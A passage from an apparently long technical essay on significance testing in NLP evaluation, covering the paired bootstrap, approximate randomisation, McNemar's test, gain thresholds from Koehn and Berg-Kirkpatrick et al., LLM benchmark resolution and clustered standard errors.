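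The five sentences satisfy only the condition on the average. Sentence 5 lies far below the others, so the distribution has a longer tail on the low side, and only 11 of the 3,125 resamples reach a gain of 14. This reading gives p = 0.0035, less than a sixth of the 0.023 that the other reading gives. Ties also matter on such a small set. If they do not count against the new tagger, 0.023 falls to 0.010. Ties are rare with BLEU on real test sets, but they decided the result when Marie and colleagues compared a translation output with a copy they had spoiled with one absurd sentence. Counting only outright losses for the better output would presumably have made the difference significant.

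The simple bootstrap is known to be less reliable when scores are skewed. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which describes a system for evaluating language models on many machines, tested this on 1,000 datasets generated from a moderately skewed distribution. Intervals taken directly from the sorted resamples contained the true value less often than the intended 95%. The BCa version, which corrects for bias and skew, came close to 95% even on small samples.

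BLEU is not an average, so neither condition holds exactly. In a comment on O'Connor's blog post *p-values, CDF's, NLP etc*, Berg-Kirkpatrick pointed out that BLEU still approaches a normal distribution as the test set grows, apart from a kink where the brevity penalty sets in. The two readings should therefore agree for BLEU too when the test set is large.

### Koehn's check against 30,000 sentences

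To test whether the bootstrap is reliable, Koehn needed pairs of systems whose true order was known, so he trained the same translation method on different source languages, always with English as the target. The Europarl corpus contains the same parliamentary speeches in 11 languages, so a Spanish–English and a Danish–English system could translate the same sentences and be scored against the same English references. Koehn treated the BLEU scores on 30,000 sentences as the true scores, then divided these sentences into smaller samples and ran the test on each.

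The bootstrap's confidence intervals for a single score did well. The Spanish system scored 28.9 BLEU on all 30,000 sentences, and 97 of the 100 samples of 300 sentences gave a 95% interval containing that score.

For comparisons between systems, Koehn recorded how often the paired bootstrap reached the 95% level. Four of the nine comparisons show the pattern:

| Comparison | True gap in BLEU | 100 sentences | 300 sentences | 600 sentences | 3,000 sentences |
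|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese over Danish | 0.5 | 7% (2% wrong) | 12% (1% wrong) | 10% | 30% |
| Spanish over Portuguese | 1.5 | 33% (1% wrong) | 60% | 84% | 100% |
| Spanish over Danish | 2.0 | 31% | 65% | 96% | 100% |
| Danish over German | 4.3 | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages outside brackets are correct conclusions, and those inside are conclusions that favour the worse system. The test detected a gap of 2.0 BLEU in 65 of 100 samples of 300 sentences. Koehn inferred that a test set of this size can reliably detect differences of at least 2 or 3 points, but warned that the figure depends on how similar the systems are.

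The gap of 0.5 is closer to the gains that many translation papers report, and the test rarely detected it. With 300 sentences, the test gave 12 right conclusions, one wrong one and 87 non-significant results. Koehn let either system win at the 95% level, so two equal systems would have produced about ten conclusions in 100 samples, five for each side, which is only slightly fewer than the 13 he found.

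The 30% for 3,000 sentences is a rough figure, because 30,000 sentences make only ten samples of that size. The test succeeded in three of them, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. If the gain has the same standard error in this comparison as in the Spanish–Danish one, then by a normal approximation the test should detect a gap of 0.5 in about 13% of samples of 300 sentences, 18% of samples of 600 and 48% of samples of 3,000. On the same assumption, a researcher would need about 7,000 sentences to detect it 80% of the time.

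Koehn also pooled the comparisons to see how often the apparent winner was the true one at each level of confidence. When a system won between 90% and 94.9% of the bootstrap resamples, it was truly better in 95% of cases. The figure was 77% for systems that won between 70% and 79.9% of the resamples, and 52% for those that won between 50% and 59.9%. Koehn concluded that the method is fairly accurate and "errs on the side of caution".

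That conclusion goes a little too far. Every pair in the experiment had a true gap of at least 0.5 BLEU, and most had gaps above 1.5, so most of the significant results were bound to point the right way. The experiment contains no pair of equal systems, so it cannot show how often the bootstrap finds a difference where none exists, which is the error rate the significance level is supposed to limit. The share of wrong conclusions also depends on how many of the compared systems really differ, and by how much, so it need not be the one in 20 that Koehn says to expect at the 95% level.

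### The dispute over the bootstrap

A year later, Riezler and Maxwell tried to supply the missing case. They built six variants of one translation system that differed only in redundant features, so they considered them essentially equal. They compared the first variant with each of the others on 2,000 short sentences, using NIST, a metric related to BLEU that gives more weight to rare and informative word sequences. The bootstrap's p-values were about half those of approximate randomisation in all five comparisons, and Riezler and Maxwell concluded that the bootstrap was more likely to produce false positives. Because they were making five comparisons, they used a stricter threshold of 0.015, at which three differences were significant under the bootstrap and none under randomisation.

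Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2014), in *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation*, list six papers from 2006 to 2011, one of them co-written by Koehn, that cite this result as evidence against the bootstrap. But Graham and colleagues examined the published pseudo-code and found that it compared a one-sided test with a two-sided one.

Riezler and Maxwell's pseudo-code for the bootstrap test performs two operations in the wrong order. It takes the absolute value of each resampled gain and then subtracts the average resampled gain. A two-sided test should subtract first, so that large deviations in both directions count. Suppose the observed gain and the average resampled gain are both 0.03, and one resample shows a gain of −0.01. Its deviation from the average is −0.04, which is larger in size than 0.03 and should count. In the published order, −0.01 becomes 0.01, subtraction gives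 −0.02, and the resample does not count. This error excludes nearly all the deviations below the average that should count. Their randomisation test had no subtraction step and was properly two-sided.

Doubling the bootstrap's p-values makes the comparison fair:

| Variants compared | Randomisation | Bootstrap, as published | Bootstrap, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
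| 1 and 3 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.079 | 0.039 | 0.078 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.026 |

The difference disappears, and in two of the five rows the doubled bootstrap is the more cautious test. Graham and colleagues leave open whether the flaw was in the experiment or only in its write-up. It was very likely in the experiment, since it is hard to see what else would make every ratio so close to two.

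Another weakness of the experiment is that its supposedly equal variants may have differed. Even randomisation gave p-values of 0.05 or less in four of the five comparisons between them. All five comparisons involve variant 1, so they are not independent, but the pattern suggests that variant 1 differed slightly from the rest. If so, the significant results were not false positives.

Graham and colleagues then compared the tests on the systems entered in a 2012 translation competition, 12 for Spanish to English and 11 for English to Spanish. They tested every pair of systems with approximate randomisation, Koehn's paired bootstrap and a corrected one-sided bootstrap, using four metrics. At the 0.05 level, the three tests led to the same conclusions for every metric. Even at 0.001, the numbers of correct conclusions differed by at most two.

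Their corrected bootstrap subtracts the average resampled gain, which in effect makes it the "twice the gain" reading, while Koehn's version counts resamples below zero. The comparison therefore also shows that the two readings agree in practice. For one pair of systems with close BLEU scores, 13 resamples counted against the better system under Koehn's reading and 14 under the other, compared with 11 shuffles under randomisation. For a pair that did not differ significantly on another metric, METEOR, the counts were 269, 275 and 260.

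### A better test cannot repair the metric

Agreement among the tests does not make them right about translation quality, so Graham and colleagues compared their conclusions with human judgement. They collected more than 140,000 ratings from online workers, who scored translations for adequacy (whether the meaning survives) and fluency. After discarding unreliable workers and adjusting for harsh and lenient ones, they tested which systems people rated significantly higher, using fluency to separate systems that tied on adequacy. These results served as the standard for the automatic metrics, with the following share of pairs correct at the 0.05 level:

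| Metric | Spanish to English (66 pairs) | English to Spanish (55 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 80.3% | 61.8% |
| NIST | 81.8% | 58.2% |
| METEOR | 78.8% | 56.4% |
| TER | 78.8% | 58.2% |

All three tests gave identical figures for each language pair, so one column per pair is enough. The same metric, however, did 18 to 24 points worse in one translation direction than in the other. For English to Spanish, the 95% interval for BLEU runs from 47.7% to 74.6%, and Graham and colleagues judge the result "effectively no better than a random coin toss".

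That verdict is slightly harsh, because the human standard is also based on significance tests, which can miss real differences. Where a difference was significant under BLEU but not in the human ratings, it may sometimes have been real. However, the 55 pairs come from only 11 systems and are not independent, so the true uncertainty is greater than the interval suggests.

Tightening the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.001 lowered BLEU's accuracy from 80.3% to 72.7% for Spanish to English and from 61.8% to 60.0% for English to Spanish. A stricter threshold guards against chance differences between samples of sentences. If BLEU consistently scores the worse system higher, that error will appear in every sample, and more data will only make the wrong result more statistically significant.

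An earlier experiment by Riezler and Maxwell shows how much the result can depend on the metric. They changed how a translation system chose among its 1,000 best candidate translations. NIST rose by 0.15 (p < 0.0001), while BLEU fell by 0.3 points (p = 0.158) and an F-score based on grammatical relations fell by 0.2 (p = 0.424). They recommended NIST because it was sensitive to small changes. But sensitivity is only useful if the metric tracks translation quality, and in the comparison with human judgement NIST got one more pair right than BLEU in one direction and two fewer in the other.

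### Choosing a test

For accuracy and other averages, a researcher can use the paired t-test instead of resampling. This test assumes that the average gain is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for large test sets because of the central limit theorem. In *Recommended Statistical Significance Tests for NLP Tasks*, Dror and Reichart (2018) list it as valid for accuracy, recall and exact match (the share of answers identical to a reference answer). For precision, F-scores, BLEU and ROUGE, they recommend the bootstrap or a permutation test such as approximate randomisation.

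McNemar's test is the usual choice for right-or-wrong answers. If b and c are the numbers of discordant items that favour each system, the common version calculates

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c)

and looks up the two-sided p-value in a chi-squared table with one degree of freedom. The formula is an approximation. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which uses the test to compare detectors of machine-written text, follows a common rule and switches to the exact coin-toss calculation when there are fewer than 25 discordant items.

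Dror and Reichart's list conflicts with the guide it accompanies. In their survey of published papers, Dror and colleagues counted a t-test on right-or-wrong answers as a mistake, even where the metric was an average, but in the list Dror and Reichart approve the t-test for exact match, which is an average of right-or-wrong answers. The conflict is harmless on large test sets. In the earlier invented example, where the new system alone is right on 25 of 100 items and the old one alone on 19, the t statistic is 0.904, and the comparable figure for McNemar's test, the square root of χ² without the continuity correction (the "− 1" in the formula), is 0.905. With only six discordant items, all in favour of the new system, the t-test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.007, while the exact calculation gives 0.016. The number of discordant items therefore matters more than the size of the test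 set.

Simulations support the view that the choice of test matters little. In 10,000 comparisons between equally good systems, *Spark-LLM-Eval* found false positive rates of 4.9% for McNemar's test, 5.1% for the t-test and 5.0% for the Wilcoxon test, against a target of 5%. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated power on data scored as right or wrong, in cases where theory predicted 80%. The paired bootstrap and two versions of McNemar's test reached a median of 79%. The exact and continuity-corrected versions of McNemar's test were more conservative, with power about 3 points lower.

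The Wilcoxon signed-rank test suits item scores with a few extreme values. It ranks the differences between two systems' scores by size, ignoring their signs, and compares the ranks of the positive differences with those of the negative ones. A huge difference on one item counts only as the highest rank. This protects the test against outliers, but the test does not quite address the difference in average score. A system that is slightly better on most sentences and much worse on a few can come out ahead on the Wilcoxon test and still have the lower average.

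On the five tagged sentences, the tests give very different one-sided p-values:

| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Sign test (counts only which tagger won each sentence) | 0.19 |
| Randomisation, all 32 arrangements | 0.094 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank, exact | 0.094 |
| Paired t-test | 0.054 |
| Bootstrap, gain at or below zero | 0.023 |
| Bootstrap, gain at least twice the observed gain | 0.0035 |

A researcher who picked the test after seeing this table could report almost any result. With two thousand sentences, most of the spread would disappear, but the sign test would still tend to miss more real differences because it ignores the size of each gain.

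Dror and colleagues condense their advice into a decision tree with two questions. The first is whether the researcher knows the distribution of the gain. If so, they recommend a parametric test such as the t-test. If not, the choice depends on the data size. They recommend the bootstrap or randomisation for small data, and a test without resampling, such as Wilcoxon or McNemar, for large data. Yet the survey in the same paper counts "using a bootstrap test with a small test set size" as an error, so a reader who follows the tree could apparently commit it.

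Dror and colleagues use "small" in two senses. In their decision tree, a small test set is one on which thousands of recalculations take a practical amount of computing time. In their survey, it is one with so few items that it may not resemble the population, which matters because the bootstrap uses the test set as a stand-in for the population. The bootstrap therefore suits test sets that are large enough to be representative and small enough to resample, but the paper gives no number for either limit.

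The upper limit now rarely matters. Stored sentence counts make resampling fast even for BLEU, so few researchers will have a test set too large for it, and the main reason to follow the tree to a less powerful test is gone. The lower limit still applies. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap confidence intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. The tree offers randomisation in the same box as the bootstrap, and randomisation is safer on a small test set because it does not use the items as a stand-in for the population. It still needs enough data, though. With four sentences, the smallest one-sided p-value it can produce is 1/16, so even a large gain would not be significant at the 0.05 level.

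## Whether a gain of a given size is significant across tasks

Many NLP researchers judge gains by rules of thumb. In translation, a gain of 0.5 BLEU traditionally counts as real, and in parsing the figure is 0.4 F1. Such rules are convenient because a reader can apply them to any published table, even when the systems' outputs are unavailable. But they work only if gains of the same size are about equally reliable, and right-or-wrong answers show that they need not be. In each of these invented cases a new system beats an old one by 2 points of accuracy:

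| Test items | Only the new system right | Only the old system right | z | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 2.24 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 210 | 190 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 5,000 | 1,050 | 950 | 2.24 | 0.03 |

Here z is the gain measured in standard errors. Let b be the number of discordant items that favour the new system and c the number that favour the old one. If the systems are equally good, b − c behaves like heads minus tails in b + c coin tosses, which has a standard deviation of √(b + c). So

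z = (b − c)/√(b + c).

In the first case this is 20/√80, or 2.24. In the second, the new system still leads by 20 items, but the two systems disagree on 400 items instead of 80, and a lead of 20 in 400 coin tosses could easily arise by chance. In the third, the rate of disagreement is the same as in the second, but the test set is five times as large. The gain becomes significant because the lead grows by a factor of 5 and the noise by only √5.

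If n is the number of test items and d the share of them that are discordant, the smallest gain that reaches two-sided significance at the 0.05 level is about

1.96 × √(d/n).

This comes to 1.8 points in the first and third cases and 3.9 points in the second. Anyone can look up n, but d depends on the pair of systems and cannot be worked out from their two published scores. *Eval Arena* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example. A model that beats another on ten items and never loses has the same ten-item lead as one that wins 55 to 45, but the exact coin-toss calculation gives a p-value of 0.002 for the first and 0.37 for the second.

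### The 2012 study of five tasks

To find out how well the rules of thumb hold, Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, compared gains with p-values for a large number of system pairs. For three tasks they could use real systems, because the organisers of public competitions had released the entries:

- 58 summarisation systems from a 2008 competition, scored with ROUGE on 48 collections of documents;
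- 21 dependency parsers, which link each word to the word it depends on, from a 2007 competition, scored by the share of correct links in 690 Chinese sentences;
- 31 translation systems from a 2010 competition, scored with BLEU on 2,034 German sentences and their English translations.

Within each competition they compared every system with every other, which for summarisation means 1,653 pairs, and ran the paired bootstrap on each pair.

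The other two tasks were word alignment, which matches the words of a sentence with those of its translation, and constituency parsing, which divides a sentence into nested phrases. For these, the researchers made as many slightly different systems as they wanted by drawing new training sets from the original one at random with replacement and training a system on each. They used the competition data to check that this method produced realistic trends.

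In the competition data, p-values fell as gains grew, steeply at first, and beyond a fairly modest gain nearly every comparison was significant. Pairs of systems from the same research group tended to reach significance with smaller gains than pairs from different groups. O'Connor, who teaches the study, asks whether this is an effect of the researchers or just paired testing working correctly. The formula above favours the second explanation, because a group's systems usually share code and training data and so disagree on fewer items.

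To turn the results into a rule, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues looked at borderline comparisons, those with p-values between 0.04 and 0.06. Summarisation had 47 of them. In 95% of these the gain was below 1.10 ROUGE, so 1.10 became the threshold. The reading notes from ÚFAL list the thresholds for all five tasks:

| Task | Metric | Test set | Related systems | Unrelated systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
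| Translation | BLEU | 2,034 sentences | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Constituency parsing | F1 | Section 23 of the *Wall Street Journal* treebank | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Dependency parsing | Correct links | 690 sentences | 1.20 | 1.51 |
| Word alignment | Alignment error rate | 100 sentences | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| Summarisation | ROUGE | 48 document collections | 1.10 (all pairs) | 1.10 (all pairs) |

On these test sets, the 0.5 BLEU rule for machine translation was somewhat stricter than necessary. The 0.4 F1 rule for parsing was too lenient, since even closely related parsers needed a gain of 0.47 F1 for significance.

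Each threshold is the 95th percentile of the borderline gains, so a gain above it will very probably be significant, but many smaller gains will be significant too. The percentile is a rough estimate because, with 47 borderline comparisons, it depends on the two or three largest gains among them.

The significance level is also more lenient than it looks. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues ordered each pair of systems so that the gain was positive, then calculated a one-sided p-value. Their 0.05 is therefore a two-sided 0.10 for anyone who did not predict which system would win. Two-sided significance at 0.05 requires a gain about 19% larger, roughly 0.33 BLEU for related systems and 0.44 for unrelated ones.

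The figures describe systems built in 2010 or earlier, evaluated on test sets that few people still use, so readers should not apply them to current papers. The study's explanation of when a threshold holds is more durable.

### Why thresholds move

On a single test set, a rule of thumb for how large a gain must be to be significant can work quite well. The number of items is fixed and the rate of disagreement varies only moderately between pairs of systems, so gains of the same size have similar p-values. According to the notes from ÚFAL, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues found such rules fairly accurate when worked out for a test set of a given size and domain. With the size fixed, the domain made little difference.

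The threshold for significance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test items. If the threshold is 0.37 BLEU on 2,034 sentences, it would be about 0.75 on 500 similar sentences and 0.17 on 10,000. A gain of 0.5 BLEU would be well below the threshold on the smaller test set and far above it on the larger one.

The similarity of the systems matters more in some tasks than in others. To reach significance, unrelated translation systems needed a gain about a third larger than related ones did, while unrelated word aligners needed one 2.24 times as large. Since the threshold is proportional to the standard error, the gain's variance was about five times as large for unrelated aligners as for related ones. A correlation of 0.9 between the scores of related systems and 0.5 between those of unrelated ones would produce this fivefold difference.

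This can mislead readers of a results table, because equal gains may not be equally significant. A typical paper compares its new system with a version of the same system that lacks one component, and also with a competitor's system, which is less similar. On the 2010 translation test set, a gain of 0.33 BLEU would probably have been significant in the first comparison but might well not have been in the second, by the study's one-sided standard. TALEP's lecture slides, *NLP models as vaccines for language problems*, quote the study's conclusion that "simple thresholds are not a replacement for significance tests".

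### How well a small p-value predicted the better parser

Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues also checked how often the apparent winner was the better system when the p-value was borderline. They treated the Brown corpus, 24,000 sentences of American writing from many genres, as if it were the whole population of English sentences, so the parser with the higher F1 on all of it counted as truly better. They then drew test sets of 1,600 sentences from the corpus and ran the bootstrap on pairs of their manufactured parsers. Of about 4,000 runs, 942 gave a p-value between 0.04 and 0.06, and in 869 of those (92%) the apparent winner was the better parser.

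That is encouraging, but the 92% also depends on how many of the pairs really differed and by how much, as does the result of Koehn's similar check on translation systems. The test sets in this experiment were also random samples of the population, which real test sets seldom are.

A second experiment dropped this advantage. The researchers ran the bootstrap on section 23 of the *Wall Street Journal* treebank, the usual test set for English parsers. They then looked at whether the winner also scored higher on two other sections of the same newspaper and on the Brown corpus:

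| p-value on section 23 | Same winner on section 22 | Same winner on section 24 | Same winner on Brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00125 to 0.0025 | 97% | 95% | 73% |
| 0.0025 to 0.005 | 92% | 92% | 60% |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 56% |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 88% | 92% | 54% |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | 87% | 78% | 51% |
| 0.04 to 0.08 | 83% | 74% | 48% |

We should expect some disagreement between sections of one newspaper, since the second section is a noisy sample too. If a system wins with a one-sided p-value of 0.05 and nothing else is known about the true difference, it should win again about 88% of the time on a new test set of the same size and kind. The 83% for section 22 is close to this, while the 74% for section 24 is lower.

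The Brown corpus is large enough to add little noise, yet among the 58 pairs with p-values between 0.04 and 0.06, the winner on section 23 also won on Brown only 48% of the time, no better than chance. The percentages are imprecise, and with so few pairs this one has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. But the percentages rise steadily as the p-values fall, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident.

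Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that a parser needed a p-value below about 0.00125 on section 23 for the result to predict performance on Brown reasonably well. A one-sided p-value of 0.00125 corresponds to a gain of about 3.0 standard errors, compared with 1.64 for a p-value of 0.05. If the thresholds for parsing scale in the same way, the gain required would rise from 0.47 F1 to nearly 0.9 for related parsers, and from 0.57 to about 1.0 for unrelated ones. The old rule of 0.4 F1 was therefore slightly too lenient for newspaper text and almost useless for other kinds of writing.

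### A gain of 6.8 points from one sentence

A very large gain can also fail to be significant. Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence in a copy of a Japanese–English translation with 10,000 repeated tokens. The original and the copy differed by 6.8 BLEU, but the difference was not significant. When they did the same to a Chinese–English translation, BLEU fell from 36.6 to 32.2, which was also not a significant difference. The differences in chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, were not significant either. When they replaced the sentence with an empty line, neither metric changed at the precision they reported.

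The drop mostly reflects the length of the one absurd sentence compared with the rest of the output, because BLEU pools its counts over the whole text. Ten thousand worthless words add no matches with the reference, but they increase the denominator of all four precisions. If the original output has N words, each precision falls to roughly N/(N + 10,000) of its old value, and so does BLEU, leaving aside the brevity penalty. The Japanese–English score fell to 73% of its old value, which would fit an output of about 27,000 words. The Chinese–English score fell to 88%, which would fit about 73,000. The same damage therefore lowered BLEU less in the longer text.

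The gap of 6.8 is not statistically significant, because it comes from only one sentence. Under approximate randomisation, swapping the two systems' outputs for any other sentence changes nothing. Half of the arrangements leave the bad sentence where it is and reproduce the full gap, and the other half reverse it. The one-sided p-value is therefore about 0.5. The paired bootstrap, which Marie and colleagues used, is also inconclusive because of the ties described earlier.

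A developer would still be wrong to ignore the fault. Marie and colleagues suggest that it could represent a real defect, such as a program that breaks down on extremely long sentences. If the defect affects one sentence in a thousand, the spoiled system really is much worse on BLEU. One occurrence shows that the defect exists but is very little evidence of how often it will recur.

Marie and colleagues conclude too broadly from the experiment that the significance of a difference is independent of its size. In the 2012 study, gain and p-value were closely related among real systems tested on the same items, because real systems differ on many sentences and no single sentence dominates the total. The altered output does not meet this condition, but a reader cannot tell this from the two BLEU scores alone.

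### Thresholds for language-model benchmarks

Rules of thumb have returned with large language models, now backed by measurements. *Eval Arena* compares thousands of pairs of models and finds that p-values can be predicted from the difference in accuracy alone, and that the difference needed for significance depends mostly on the benchmark. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, a model had to lead by at least 6.7 percentage points, or 11 problems, to reach p = 0.05, and by about 5 points to reach even p = 0.20.

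A gain of less than 6.1 points on HumanEval has almost no chance of being significant. Any two models of roughly similar accuracy disagreed on at least about 20 problems, whatever the size of the gap between them. With 20 disagreements, the better model must win at least 15 to 5 to reach two-sided significance, which is a lead of 10 problems, or 6.1 points.

The correlation of about 0.5 that Wang found between most models' scores turns this regularity into a formula. At that correlation, the variance of the gain per question is about p(1 − p), where p is a model's accuracy, and the smallest significant gain is about

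1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The variance p(1 − p) also follows from simple assumptions about question difficulty. If each question has a probability u of being answered correctly, the same for two models of similar ability, the models disagree on it with probability 2u(1 − u). Wang assumes that u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, in which most questions are either very easy or very hard. The average probability of disagreement is then p(1 − p). Two models near 50% accuracy should thus disagree on about 25% of the questions, and two models near 90% on about 9%. On 1,000 questions, the smallest significant gain would be 3.1 points near 50% accuracy and 1.9 points near 90%.

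Wang also publishes measured standard errors for individual benchmarks. In February 2026, the figures for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for models to fix, implied that a typical pair of models had to differ by 3.7 points for the difference to be significant. On SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 problems, the threshold was 2.9 points. Both thresholds are for one attempt per problem by each model. Wang notes that the problems in SWE-bench are clustered and that correcting for this would widen the confidence intervals.

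The differences between benchmarks can be much larger than this. *MedHELM* (2025), an evaluation of language models on medical tasks, reports the smallest gain that a paired test would detect on each benchmark with 80% power at the 0.05 level, averaged over pairs of the same nine models. This gain ranges from 0.008 on PatientInstruct to 0.087 on N2C2, which is about eleven times as large. Within a benchmark, it usually varies little from pair to pair. On N2C2, its standard deviation is 0.010. NoteExtract is an exception, with an average of 0.009 and a standard deviation of 0.011, so using the average as a threshold would be badly wrong for some pairs.

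*MedHELM* presents these figures as evidence that the differences it found between models are significant, but establishing this also requires comparing each difference with the figure for its benchmark.

Closely related models are an exception to the rule of one threshold per benchmark, as they were in 2012. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* examines the ten best models on a public leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions. The models ranked second and third differ by 1.73 points, and those ranked fifth and sixth by 1.88. The scores of the first pair have a correlation of 0.93, and those of the second pair 0.45. If the questions are treated as independent, the smallest significant gain works out at about 0.3 points for the first pair and 0.9 for the second. It is only about 0.1 for the models ranked third and fourth, whose scores have a correlation of 0.99.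 These two presumably have a common origin and give nearly identical answers.

The same paper compares five open models of similar size on four other benchmarks, making 40 comparisons. It counts a gap as resolved if the benchmark is large enough to detect a gap of that size with 80% power, which requires a gap of at least 2.8 standard errors. None of the seven gaps of 2 points or less met this standard, while six of the ten between 2 and 5 points did, as did all 23 above 5 points. This looks like a usable rule for leaderboards of that kind, but it has the same weakness as the older ones. A gap of 0.46 points was borderline significant on HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions (p = 0.049 by one version of McNemar's test and 0.054 by another), but the same gap on HumanEval would be less than one problem.

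The formula for the threshold becomes unreliable on very small test sets. *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, uses 3.42 × √(d/n), the version for 80% power at a significance level of 0.01. Its five best fine-tuned systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of its 322 items, which gives a threshold of 3.6 points. The largest gap among them is 2.8 points, so *PolyRoute* concludes that the benchmark cannot separate them.

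The conclusion is sensible, but the figure of 3.6 points is questionable. A gain cannot exceed the share of discordant items, so to reach 3.6 points one system would have to win all of the dozen or so items on which the two disagree. For a single language, with 26 items and 3% of them discordant, *PolyRoute* lists a threshold of 11.6 points, which no pair of systems could reach. As with McNemar's test, the exact coin-toss calculation is more reliable when so few items are discordant.

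### Gains that people would agree with

Wang illustrates the difference between a significant gain and an important one with two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions. One has a 60% chance of being right on each question and the other has 61%. If each model answers once, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the 1-point gain can't be distinguished from noise. If each answers thousands of times, the gain becomes highly significant. If each answers many times and submits its most frequent answer to each question, both score 100%. The true difference is the same in all three cases, so the p-value cannot determine whether it matters.

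Human judgement provides an independent standard for assessing metric gains in translation. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) studied how large a gain must be on each metric before people notice it. They used a private Microsoft dataset of human ratings for 6,530 pairs of translation systems in 94 languages. For each size of gain, they took the 300 pairs with the closest gains and counted how often the human raters ranked the two systems in the same order as the metric. They fitted a smooth curve to the results.

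Besides BLEU and chrF, they studied newer metrics that use neural networks to score translations, among them COMET-22, xCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi-22. The last of these needs no reference translation. The gains required for each level of agreement were:

| Agreement with human ranking | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | CometKiwi-22 | xCOMET-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
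| 65% | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 1.63 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 1.24 |
| 90% | never | 3.05 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1.99 |
| 95% | never | never | 1.53 | 1.18 | 2.74 |

A gain of 0.5 BLEU, the threshold in the old rule, was comfortably significant in the 2012 study, but it agrees with human raters only about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even a gain of 2 BLEU reaches only 77%. The true figure for 0.5 BLEU may be slightly higher, because the fitted curve probably underestimates agreement a little for very small gains. The curve has to start at half its maximum when the gain is zero, and BLEU's maximum is below 90%, so it starts below 45%, although two systems with equal BLEU scores should give 50%.

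A gain of the same size also means different things on different metrics. A one-point gain in CometKiwi-22 agrees with human judgments more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 65% for BLEU. A researcher who judges CometKiwi gains by BLEU standards would therefore dismiss many that people would confirm.

How well a gain in a metric matches human judgment, like its significance, depends on whether the systems are related. A gain of 2 BLEU agreed with the human ranking about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but about 55% of the time when the systems were unrelated. Kocmi and colleagues advise against ever using BLEU, chrF or similar word-matching metrics to compare unrelated systems. CometKiwi-22 performed much better on both kinds of pair.

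They link this to the finding of Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues that unrelated systems need about a third more BLEU to reach the same p-value, but the two results have different causes. Unrelated systems need the larger gain because comparing them is noisier, and a larger test set would compensate for that noise. On the 2010 test set, a gain of 2 BLEU would have been far beyond the significance threshold whether or not the systems were related, so low agreement with human raters at that gain suggests a fault in the metric. BLEU gives higher scores to wording that resembles the reference, and unrelated systems differ in style as well as quality. If BLEU scores one system's style higher for this reason, a larger test set will not correct the error.

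Kocmi and colleagues also argue that their agreement figures are more stable than p-values. They took pairs of systems from a 2023 competition and sampled test sets of increasing size from the available sentences. The average gain in CometKiwi-22 hardly changed as the test sets grew, while the p-value kept falling.

The agreement figure depends only on the gain, so a gain of 1 BLEU gets the same figure on 100 sentences as on 10,000, although on 100 sentences it could easily be due to chance. In Kocmi and colleagues' own experiment, the gain fluctuated most on test sets of under 500 sentences. The figure therefore cannot replace a significance test. They recommend reporting both together with the gain, and they consider the test especially important when the gain is small.

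High agreement means that the average human ratings of the two systems fell in the same order as their metric scores. This can happen even when the ratings are almost equal, so someone who reads a single page from each system might not notice a difference.

The thresholds were reasonably accurate on 1,414 other pairs of systems from the 2022 and 2023 competitions, though not for every metric. COMET-22 agreed with human raters more often than predicted, and an older metric, COMET-21, much less often. Agreement has also fallen over time. BLEU gave the higher score to the system that human raters preferred in 73.9% of pairs from 2019 to 2021, but in only 61.3% of pairs from 2022 and 2023. For CometKiwi-22, agreement fell from 84.3% to 74.5%. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that newer systems may be closer in quality, that the newer test sets cover more varied text, and that a change in the rating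 procedure may have contributed. Almost none of the systems they studied were large language models, so their thresholds, like those of 2012, may not apply to the systems that people now compare.

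## What a significant result does not show about new data, other metrics and retraining

A significance test over test items measures only the noise that comes from which items happened to be in the test set. It assumes that the items are independent, that they resemble the text people care about, and that the metric scores them correctly. It also treats each system as the single trained copy that produced the outputs. A highly significant gain can disappear when one of these assumptions doesn't hold.

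### Items from the same article

Questions about the same article are not independent, so a test set made of them holds less information than its size suggests. Social scientists handle this problem with clustered standard errors, and Miller gives a version for language-model benchmarks. Let d be the gain on one item (1, 0 or −1 for right-or-wrong answers), d̄ the average gain and n the number of items. The ordinary standard error of the gain is

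(1/n) × √(sum over items of (d − d̄)²),

and the clustered one is

(1/n) × √(sum over articles of (sum over the article's items of (d − d̄))²).

The clustered formula adds up the deviations within each article and then squares each sum. If the deviations within an article tend to have the same sign, the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the two formulas give about the same result.

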